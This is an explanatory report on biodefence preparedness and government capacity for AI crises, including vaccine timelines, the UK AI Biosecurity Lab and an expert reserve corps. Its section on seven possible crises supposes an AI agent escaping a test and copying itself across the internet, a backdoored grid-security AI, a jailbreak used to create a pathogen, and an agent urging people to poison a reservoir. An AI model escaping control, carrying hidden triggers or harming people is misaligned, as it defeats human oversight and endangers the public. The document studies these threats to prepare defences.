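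To limit the spread of a contagious disease, officials isolate patients, trace their contacts and, if that fails, restrict gatherings. For anthrax, they would instead look for everyone exposed and give them antibiotics. American states hold most quarantine powers, so governors can respond differently to the same outbreak. California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order on 19 March 2020, more than two months after scientists published the virus's genome. Agreeing on triggers beforehand, as Panjabi recommends, could speed up such decisions. Britain is also drafting emergency legislation in advance, according to the government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*.

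Stockpiled medicines are the fastest treatment, if the right ones exist. The US Strategic National Stockpile holds antibiotics for anthrax and enough smallpox vaccine for every American, though local health workers still have to hand them out. But a stockpile only covers threats its buyers expected. In May 2026, the WHO declared an international emergency over Bundibugyo virus, a cause of Ebola disease. The licensed Ebola vaccine targets a different species of the virus, and there were urgent calls for vaccine proposals. Guerra said in RAND's October podcast that novelty to the human immune system was perhaps the most important feature of history's worst pandemics. A stockpile is least likely to contain a vaccine for a pathogen that is new in this way.

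### Why masks and cleaner air help early

A filter catches particles whatever they contain, so unlike a vaccine, it doesn't have to match the pathogen. An N95 respirator, a close-fitting mask, filters at least 95% of the particles used to test it. Health workers can wear one from the first patient onwards, before anyone knows whether the disease spreads through the air. This protects them, keeps the hospital staffed and makes them less likely to infect other patients.

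Building managers can also clean indoor air by bringing in more outdoor air, filtering it, or using ultraviolet lamps that inactivate microbes. If an infected person releases virus into a well-mixed room at a steady rate, its concentration eventually settles at about:

concentration = release rate ÷ (room volume × air changes per hour)

An air change replaces or cleans a volume of air equal to the room's. Going from two air changes an hour to six cuts the concentration by two-thirds. People standing close to the patient would benefit less, and cleaner air does little against a disease that spreads through food or touch.

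Even modest reductions in transmission help early in an outbreak. If each infected person infects *R* others, then:

new cases after *n* rounds of infection = starting cases × *R*ⁿ

Suppose there are 50 cases and *R*, the average number of people each case infects, is 2.5. The fifth round of infections would bring about 4,900 new cases. If masks cut transmission by 25% and cleaner air cut the remaining transmission by 20%, *R* would fall to 1.5 and the fifth round would bring about 380. The outbreak would still be growing, but hospitals and vaccine developers would have more time.

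Those percentages are only illustrative. Laboratory tests show that good filters remove particles, but their effect on infections in daily life is less certain. Randomised trials that encouraged the public to wear masks have found small or unclear benefits, partly because many people wore them inconsistently. The case for respirators is stronger for hospital staff, who can get training and one that fits.

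Governments also have to maintain their stocks. The United States used up much of its supply of N95 respirators in the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced them when COVID-19 arrived. In its new pandemic strategy, Britain promises to keep replenishing protective equipment in a variety of products and sizes. The variety matters because a respirator leaks if it fits badly.

### How long COVID-19 countermeasures took

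The Group of Seven countries endorsed the 100 Days Mission in 2021. It aims to have accurate tests, initial treatments and vaccines ready for large-scale production within 100 days of the WHO declaring an international emergency. The WHO declared one for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, so the deadline would have been 9 May.

| Stage | Date | Days after scientists published the genome |
|---|---|---|
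| Scientists publish the genome | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna settles its vaccine design | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| US regulators authorise the CDC's test | 4 February 2020 | 24 |
| First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
| British trial shows that dexamethasone reduces deaths | 16 June 2020 | 157 |
| Moderna and Pfizer start their large final trials | 27 July 2020 | 198 |
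| Pfizer announces its first results | 9 November 2020 | 303 |
| Britain authorises Pfizer's vaccine | 2 December 2020 | 326 |
| All American adults become eligible for vaccination | 19 April 2021 | 464 |

Only the test met the target, and the CDC's early kits were faulty. Dexamethasone missed the target by about five weeks, even though it was a cheap steroid that hospitals already had. The British trial needed about three months from its first patient to show that the drug worked. It moved quickly because its procedures were simple and it enrolled patients in hospitals across the country. An American emergency network of hospitals could do the same if its contracts and staff were ready before an outbreak.

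### Where AI could save time

Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in two days because scientists had already spent years studying related coronaviruses. It took another 63 days to make and check the vaccine before the first volunteer received it. Human testing then took 238 days before any company had evidence that its vaccine prevented disease. That was nearly three-quarters of the time between the publication of the virus's genome and Britain's authorisation of a vaccine.

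If AI had made the design instant and halved the next 63 days, the vaccine would have arrived about a month earlier, still more than 290 days after the genome became available. A month could save many lives in a pandemic, but faster design alone would not come close to meeting the 100-day target.

Vaccine trials take a long time because volunteers need weeks to develop immunity, and researchers then have to wait for enough of them to catch the disease. Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial enrolled more than 43,000 people and based its first results on 94 cases. If officials contained an outbreak well, few volunteers would be exposed and a trial might never finish. American regulators also asked COVID-19 vaccine developers for a median of two months' safety follow-up after the last dose, which would use up about 60 days of the 100-day target.

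The US Food and Drug Administration's "animal rule" lets companies use animal studies to show that a product works when testing its effectiveness in people would be unethical or impractical. Companies must still test its safety in people. The agency has approved anthrax and smallpox treatments this way, although animals may respond to a treatment differently from people.

AI may save the most time if developers use it before an outbreak. They could design a prototype vaccine for each important family of viruses and test its safety in people, then change only the part that has to match a new virus when one appears. A broad enough vaccine might not need changing. The UK Government reports that a University of Cambridge team has developed the first vaccine designed entirely by AI, intended to protect against whole viral families. Researchers would still need trials to find out how well such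 a vaccine works, but they could run many of them before an emergency.

AI could also search existing drugs for ones that might work against a new pathogen. Doctors already know a lot about the safety of these drugs, and factories already make them.

Laboratory testing could become the bottleneck for entirely new designs. Feldman and Feldman warn that experiments are too slow and expensive to keep up with the number of proteins AI can design. Like software maintainers, who struggle to keep up with the flaws AI finds, laboratories would need more people and equipment to benefit fully from AI. Feldman and Feldman also say that universities need to do more of the work on rare and engineered pathogens, because companies mostly work on common diseases with large markets.

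#### Factories and distribution

AI would save less time in manufacturing and distribution. In 2020, the American government paid companies to make vaccine doses before trials had finished, accepting that it might have to throw them away. This saved months, but fewer than 3 million Americans had received a dose by 30 December, when the goal was 20 million by the end of the year. AI can help plan deliveries, but people still have to fill vials, keep them cold, staff clinics and persuade worried patients to get vaccinated.

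Britain has tried to shorten the manufacturing stage through a ten-year partnership with Moderna, which has opened a vaccine plant at Harwell in Oxfordshire. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues worry that China increasingly dominates the production of some drug ingredients. A country with an authorised treatment and a working factory could still run short if another government stopped exporting those ingredients.

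### The RAND and Belfer strategies

Two American strategies published in August 2026 take different approaches to biological attacks. RAND's strategy combines nine layers of safeguards to make an attack harder to carry out. For example, it would give legitimate scientists, but not the general public, access to the most sensitive biological data, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

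RAND calls layering several safeguards "defence in depth". Four safeguards that each stopped half of all attempts would together stop about 94% if they worked independently. In practice they would probably stop fewer, because someone skilled enough to evade one may also know how to evade the next.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, at Harvard's Belfer Center, also want strong prevention but say more about what to do when it fails. They propose creating a federal authority for emergency clinical trials and requiring major hospitals to be ready to join them. Biotechnology companies would commit research and manufacturing capacity in advance, much as airlines commit planes to the American military for emergencies. The government would also fund protective equipment, tests, treatments and prototype vaccines for the most worrying viral families, and set up specialist emergency teams.

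The strategies are mostly compatible, but a government with limited money has to decide which parts to fund first. RAND's checks could stop a small group that has to buy materials and look up information, but they would do much less against a state with its own laboratories. Better hospitals and trials would help against either attacker and in a natural outbreak, but they can't prevent the first infections. A government preparing for a pandemic ten times as deadly as COVID-19, the scale RAND plans for, would want both.

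### Which attackers a strong response could deter

Both strategies are based on the idea that a strong response can discourage an attack. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call this "deterrence by resilience". They want adversaries to doubt that a biological attack would succeed, spread widely or give them an advantage. They argue that the traditional approaches, blocking attacks and threatening punishment, are increasingly insufficient.

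Resilience still works partly by denying attackers what they want, so it is closer to the traditional approach than it may sound. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, describes Britain's biological strategy as implicitly based on denial.

The argument is most convincing for a government that wants a military advantage. Such a government has less to gain from an attack if it expects its enemy to identify the pathogen within days and protect most soldiers and workers. It also has to worry about retaliation and about a contagious disease spreading to its own people.

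A group with a limited aim might give up on a biological attack if it expected the authorities to stop the outbreak quickly. Members of a religious commune in Oregon had such an aim in 1984, when they contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella as part of a plan to influence a local election, making 751 people ill.

Deterrence is much weaker against people who want mass death or attention. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo kept trying to make biological weapons in the 1990s despite repeated failures, and later killed people with nerve gas. Someone seeking notoriety might be satisfied with a small outbreak and a national panic. Deterrence also does not prevent accidents.

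This is a problem for the theory, because one of the main fears about AI is that it will give small groups and individuals abilities that once required a state programme, and such people may be the hardest to deter. Deterrence also requires attackers to know about a country's defences and believe that they work. A government would therefore have to publicise some of its preparations while keeping their weaknesses secret.

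A RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues concluded in August 2025 that biology currently favours the attacker, according to the blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. A country might therefore have to improve its response a great deal to deter a determined attacker. The better reason to fund a fast response is that it saves lives whatever caused the outbreak, with any deterrence an added benefit.

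### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which it called the world's first dedicated organisation of its kind. The lab will initially use AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. According to the government's text, reproduced by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, it will be an independent non-profit that works with Britain's public health, animal health and defence laboratories. It will also work with the medicines regulator to prepare for emergencies and AI-designed drugs.

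The lab will receive £100 million of public money. OpenAI has committed £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has committed up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research will collaborate on research and tools.

Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported that details of the lab's remit and operations had not yet emerged. The government also announced a separate £65 million for biological surveillance and countermeasures against priority pathogens.

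Up to two-thirds of the lab's headline funding therefore comes from companies, mostly in forms, such as credits, that it can spend only on their products. Credits can't pay for a laboratory technician, a clinical trial or a freezer, and their value depends on the prices the companies set. The lab could end up with more AI-generated designs than it has money to test, unless other parts of government pay for the experiments.

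Laboratories that depend on American companies also risk losing access to their models. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models for foreign nationals in June 2026, a British laboratory using them would have lost access. A similar order during an outbreak could interrupt urgent work. The laboratory could reduce this risk by keeping its data in formats that other models can use, regularly testing alternatives, and negotiating emergency access with both the companies and the American government.

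The lab may also find it awkward to criticise its donors, though it may need to, because they make AI models that could increase biological risk. Some people have worked for both the government and AI companies. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes praise for the project from Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. The planned scientific advisory committee could help protect the lab's independence if most of its members had no financial ties to the companies, and if the lab could publish unwelcome findings without the companies' permission.

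The arrangement could still benefit Britain. The lab gets early access to models it could not build itself, and scientists can learn where AI speeds up their work. The government should judge the arrangement by how many useful countermeasures reach trials, rather than by the number of designs or the value of the credits used.

### Who coordinates biodefence in the White House

The United States has more money and larger drug companies, but federal coordination has been unstable. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, citing an August 2026 Washington Post investigation, reports that about 30 people worked on biosecurity at the White House by the end of the Biden administration. They coordinated the agencies that deal with biological hazards and gave scientific advice to senior officials.

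The Trump administration cut the White House biosecurity team, and at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. It also closed the National Security Council's health security unit and the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. It reopened the pandemic office in spring 2026, after an Ebola outbreak started in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, drawing on the same investigation, reported that the White House was relying on a small group that included a junior fellow without access to classified information, a part-time RAND employee, two CIA employees and an Air Force doctor. However capable they are, five people would struggle to cover every agency around the clock during an attack, and the fellow could not read a classified assessment of who was responsible.

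The administration was also reviving some of this work by August. OpenAI had briefed the White House and about six agencies on biological risks. A former health official who had led the first Trump administration's rapid COVID-19 vaccine effort was working on AI-designed defences at the Pentagon. His colleagues were analysing billions of possible changes to antibodies to prepare for new coronaviruses. A White House official said the administration's commitment was "clear and ongoing". In November, the administration issued its overdue DNA screening policy.

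Most of these steps concern research or prevention, and they leave open who would run the response to an attack. Health officials would want to warn the public, the FBI would want to protect evidence, and the Pentagon might want scarce medicines for its troops. Someone close to the president has to settle such disputes within hours, and that person needs to know the agencies beforehand.

The national plan also needs work. War on the Rocks criticised the 2022 National Biodefense Strategy as an example of fragmentation, with five goals ranging from pandemic preparedness to laboratory safety. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* urged the administration to restore White House capacity and update national strategies. Restoring the staff is more urgent, since a new strategy would achieve little without people to carry it out.

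A revised strategy could include AI more directly. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its long-term research programme, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*. The commission wants the United States to invest in AI for diagnosis and countermeasures, and in safeguards for AI models.

### What exercises have found

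An exercise can test these arrangements before a real emergency. Britain held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in its history, in autumn 2025. Thousands of people took part, from emergency workers to ministers. The three main days covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. The designers kept the details secret so that participants would react as they might in a real crisis.

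Officials used Pegasus to test the Biothreats Radar, a system that combines information about biological threats from across government. They then used the system in a real hantavirus outbreak in 2026. Early findings from Pegasus also informed the pandemic strategy that Britain published in March. The strategy includes new services for mass testing and contact tracing, larger stocks of testing chemicals, and a review of how departments would keep essential services running.

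The government's announcement describes these remedies but not the failures that led to them. A full report on the exercise is due in winter 2026, according to the UK Government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) page. That report will be more useful if it gives times, such as how long it took to issue a hospital alert or deliver masks, because a later exercise could then show whether the response had become faster.

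The WHO ran a shorter international exercise, Polaris II, in April 2026. allAfrica's *Practicing Today for Tomorrow's Emergencies* (2026) reported that 26 countries and territories and about 600 experts practised their response to a fictional new bacterium, including how they would activate their emergency workforces and share information.

The United States does not appear to have published findings from a comparable recent exercise. Its best-known exercise, Crimson Contagion, simulated a flu pandemic in 2019. A draft report found that agencies were confused about their roles, funding was inadequate, and the country could not make enough protective equipment, vaccines or needles. COVID-19 exposed many of the same problems a few months later.

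An exercise simulating an AI-enabled attack would need complications that a natural outbreak lacks. The organisers could have patients fall ill in several cities at once, make the standard drug ineffective, or cut off the hospitals' computers on the second day. They could also tell participants that the AI model their scientists were using had gone offline.

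## Staff, money and secure computing for a rapid response

A government can learn from an exercise which experts it lacks, but hiring and vetting one can take most of a year. Before a crisis, agencies therefore need to find people who understand both AI and the field under threat, get them security clearances, and agree on contracts. They also need computers approved for secret work, access to the models involved, and roles that everyone has practised.

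Most of the experts needed for a rapid response work outside government. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, O'Brien, Williams and colleagues studied how quickly the United States could bring them in. The study concluded that a crisis would require experts within days or weeks, while federal hiring usually takes months. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Institute for Law & AI and the research group Cambridge ERA produced it in November 2025.

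### Seven possible crises

O'Brien and colleagues describe seven crises that they consider plausible within two to five years:

- A public model works out secret details of American satellite coverage from unclassified material.
- A military warning system issues alerts without the required checks by two human analysts.
- A hostile state hides a backdoor in an AI system that helps run critical infrastructure.
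- An American espionage agent escapes from a test and copies itself across the internet.
- Hackers steal a model with strong biological design abilities and share its weights.
- Someone jailbreaks a model and uses it to create and release a new pathogen.
- A drug company's AI agent designs a toxic chemical and tries to get people to put it in a reservoir.

The researchers chose only crises in which AI specialists could help substantially, so their list can't be used to estimate how often a government would need these specialists. The specialists' work in these crises would differ by field. In the backdoor case, they would do much of the central work of finding the hidden trigger and designing a safe way to override the system. After a biological attack, they could work out whether AI was involved, trace the models and fix the safeguards, but doctors and public-health laboratories would still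 have to contain the outbreak.

### One expert's route into government

In the study's backdoor case, power-grid operators use an AI system to detect intrusions. A week after a hostile country invades an American ally, power flows start to fluctuate and the system stops reporting a familiar kind of probe. The operators suspect a backdoor but can't find one, and turning the system off could disrupt the grid.

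When an agency needs help from a backdoor specialist at a leading AI company, a hiring manager first has to find one and judge whether that person is qualified. Many managers lack the technical knowledge to do this quickly, and normal hiring filters may reject a good researcher who has no advanced degree.

The agency then has to choose a legal way to bring her in. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow people from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres, whose home institutions can keep paying them. But it excludes for-profit companies, so the agency can't use it for her. It could appoint her as an expert or consultant, but regulations bar people in those posts from doing the work of the agency's regular employees, so officials would have to check her job description for overlap.

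Schedule A, a set of exceptions to the normal hiring rules, may work better. One exception covers a "critical hiring need" and allows a 30-day appointment that the agency can extend once. The Institute for Law & AI and its partners think an agency could conceivably use it within days or a couple of weeks.

She still needs a clearance, and ethics lawyers must check whether her job or shares create a conflict of interest. The study gives these times for the main steps, but not for the ethics review.

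| Step | Usual time | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 3 to 6 months | An appointment for a critical hiring need |
| Secret clearance | Several months | An interim clearance, which can save several months |
| Top Secret clearance with access to specially restricted intelligence | At least 6 months, often a year or more | An interim clearance |
| Transferring a clearance from another agency | Weeks or months | Agencies accepting one another's decisions |
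| Building pass, computer and system access | A few weeks | Preparing them in advance |

The agency can run some of these steps at the same time, so the total wait depends on how well it organises them. If hiring took four months, her Top Secret clearance started at the same time and took nine, and her equipment took another three weeks, she would start almost ten months after the request. By comparison, the whole Fable suspension lasted 19 days. At UK AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, models' hacking ability would double twice while she waited.

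Interim clearances would help, but some agencies restrict holders so tightly that they can do little useful work. Many experts can't get any clearance because they are not American citizens. Non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. Past drug use can also delay or disqualify applicants, and agencies apply the standards differently.

#### Buying expertise through a contract

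An agency can also contract with a company for staff. Under normal procurement rules, choosing a supplier can take up to two years, although officials can skip open competition when the need is urgent. A better approach is to agree on terms with several suppliers in advance and place orders when a crisis begins. These contracts usually take several months or more to set up, but each order then takes a few weeks to two months. The Federal Emergency Management Agency has long used similar contracts for disasters.

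Contractors need clearances too. They can investigate and advise, but they can't direct federal employees or make decisions the law reserves for officials. An agency therefore needs enough experts of its own to question a contractor's advice.

### A reserve cleared in advance

O'Brien and colleagues propose a National AI Reserve Corps so that the government can finish the slow work of recruiting experts and granting security clearances before a crisis. Members would keep their normal jobs until the government called them up. A specialist in backdoors, for example, could then start within days.

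Reservists would be "special government employees", who can work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their outside salaries. They would train with federal agencies, perhaps twice a year and alongside AI conferences that many already attend. Former officials told the researchers that civilian reserves are especially vulnerable to poor coordination, because members come from different organisations and may not know who is in charge.

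The study leaves open which agency should run the reserve. Homeland Security has emergency powers and experience with surge staffing, but several researchers at AI companies said they would be less likely to join a programme it ran. NIST understands the technology but has little experience of crises. The Energy Department has scientific expertise but isn't primarily an emergency agency, and a White House programme might not survive a change of president.

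A reserve would cost far less than keeping the same people on staff. Employing 200 specialists full-time at $195,200, the top ordinary federal salary in 2025, would cost about $39 million a year. Calling up 200 reservists for 20 working days at the same rate would cost about $3 million. Their first Top Secret clearances would add at least $1 million, and training and administration would cost extra in either case.

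Some members of a reserve may be unavailable in an emergency. An AI company whose own systems are under attack will need its security staff just when the government calls them up. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an institution that lends an expert can end the assignment at any time. The government should therefore recruit more reservists than it expects to need and get firm commitments from their employers. Congress could also protect reservists' jobs, as it does for military reservists.

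### What the government has built since

In June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 ordered something similar, directing the Office of Personnel Management to create an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", which Horizon describes as a vetted pool of outside experts. Executive Order 14409 directed the same office to expand cybersecurity hiring through the U.S. Tech Force, which places technologists in agencies for limited terms.

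The Tech Force dates from December 2025. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* explains that the programme plans cohorts of 1,000 fellows serving one or two years, with teams of 30 to 40 at most large agencies. It received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Horizon launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship in June 2026 to place technical and policy experts in federal offices quickly.

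It is unclear how much of this capacity exists yet. Planned cohorts and expressions of interest show ambition and demand, but there appears to be no public count of the people the Tech Force or Horizon's new fellowship has placed, or one for the strategic reserve. The government could publish how many people it has hired and cleared, and how long they took to report for duty in an exercise, without naming anyone.

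Tech Force fellows wouldn't replace a reserve, because they leave their old jobs for a year or more. They could become the in-house experts who supervise reservists in an emergency. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, wants a part-time Tech Force Reserve as well. It suggests Congress give the Department of War $100 million for a pilot, including pay and security clearances.

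### Secure computing and access to models

Cleared experts also need a copy of the model on computers approved for classified information. Their investigation may require them to compare the model's answers with secret intelligence, which they can't send to a company's ordinary servers.

UK AISI's hacking tests show that computing time can be cheap. It is harder to get approved machines that can run a frontier model and the developer's permission to install it on them.

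The Energy Department's national laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, according to Horizon. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, also have experts on biological weapons. The June memorandum called for more high-security computing facilities, an AI "test range", and a plan to make sure national security agencies have enough computing power.

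Horizon's account does not give capacities or opening dates for the new facilities. The NSA and US Cyber Command were still studying how to run leading commercial models safely on the most secret networks. The America First Policy Institute lists a shortage of classified computing among the reasons government AI projects stall or fail.

Contracts also have to guarantee access to the right AI models. After an incident, investigators may need the exact version involved, a copy without its usual safeguards, and the developer's logs. Responders also need a guarantee that their tools won't become unavailable, as Fable did in June.

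The memorandum requires national security agencies to use contract terms to ensure that no company can disable or degrade the systems they rely on, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). It also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the administration's policy. That gives officials leverage, but they could lose a capable model and the goodwill of people they hope to recruit as reservists.

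### CAISI and UK AISI compared

CAISI has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer. Congress provided $10 million, and the other $5 million is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

The funding ratio implies a British budget of just under $90 million. Transformer gives neither that budget nor the two headcounts alongside the comparison, so readers can't check either ratio. The funding ratio also depends on whether the loan is counted. Without it, UK AISI would have almost nine times as much as CAISI. Neither ratio includes help from other agencies, such as the national security specialists CAISI can call on. The British institute is probably much better funded, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

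UK AISI is also closer to decision-makers than CAISI is. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in 2025. CAISI has strong technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI, but it had little apparent influence on the Fable decision.

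More money would solve only some of these problems. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed, while the draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that $20 million would let CAISI do a little more of what it already does. Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI from Commerce to the Energy, War or State Department, whose missions might suit security work better.

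### CISA's lost staff

CISA has many more practical duties in a cyber emergency, but by June 2026 it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, according to Horizon. Even an unchanged workload would have meant about 50% more work for each remaining employee, and that month's executive order gave the agency extra work.

In November 2026 the president nominated a director, who needs the Senate's approval. An acting director can issue orders, but companies may hesitate to make a long-term arrangement that depends on someone who could soon leave. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which had a central role in drafting the order, has only a few dozen staff and has lost some of its AI specialists.

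### Permanent staff, reservists or contractors

| | Permanent staff | Reservists | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Available at once | Days if already cleared, otherwise months | Weeks to two months under an existing contract |
| Knowledge of new models | Can go out of date | Usually current | Depends on the supplier |
| Conflicts of interest | May have to sell shares | Often keep their shares and outside jobs | The employer may want future government work |
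| Main weakness | Low pay makes recruitment hard | Employers may not release them | They can't make government decisions |

The America First Policy Institute puts the median pay of software engineers at AI companies above $500,000, more than twice the top ordinary federal salary. Agencies can pay bonuses, but total pay usually can't exceed about $250,000. Members of a reserve don't have to give up their salaries for years, and they keep working with the newest systems.

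Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid when a government borrows staff from AI companies. If an OpenAI model caused a crisis, OpenAI's engineers would know the most about it but would also have the most to lose from an honest investigation. Federal criminal law generally bars government employees, including temporary ones, from working on a matter that directly affects their own finances or an outside employer's. An agency can sometimes waive this rule, but lawyers would have to consider each case during the emergency.

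The developer's engineers might be biased in its favour, while a rival company's engineers might be biased against it and could learn its trade secrets during the investigation. The safest arrangement would be for the developer's staff to explain the system and help repair it as company representatives, while government employees and reservists from universities or research centres judge what went wrong. This arrangement needs planning because the reservists may never have worked with the model.

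Permanent employees can also feel loyal to a former employer, but they don't expect to return to it in two weeks. Officials should judge them by their interests and conduct rather than where they used to work. The White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI, and Transformer links the decision partly to White House hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. If experts think a previous job could end their government career, fewer will apply.

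#### The argument over leaner agencies

The administration has cut the federal workforce in the name of efficiency. The America First Policy Institute, which favors a leaner and more flexible government, argues that rigid hiring rules put off good candidates and that strong job protection makes managers reluctant to hire. It proposes hiring technologists for limited terms, with fewer rules and better pay. It also expects that shrinking the bureaucracy will make important offices more attractive to them.

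This argument is strongest for specialists whose knowledge goes out of date quickly. Keeping hundreds of them on the payroll would be expensive, and some would fall behind the companies they were meant to understand. The institute asks Congress to give CAISI more money and a permanent legal basis, so it doesn't want a smaller government everywhere.

Critics think the cuts have gone too far. In October, Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) called on the government to start rebuilding its expertise immediately. Horizon reports doubts that CISA can carry out its new duties.

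The critics' case is stronger for continuous work. CISA needs staff who know which water company to call and whether it has installed a patch, and a reservist who arrives for two weeks won't have the relationships to know this. A reserve also creates work for permanent staff, who have to recruit and vet the experts, assign tasks and check the results. Federal hiring teams are often understaffed even in normal times, so cutting them further would slow the surge meant to make up for a smaller workforce.
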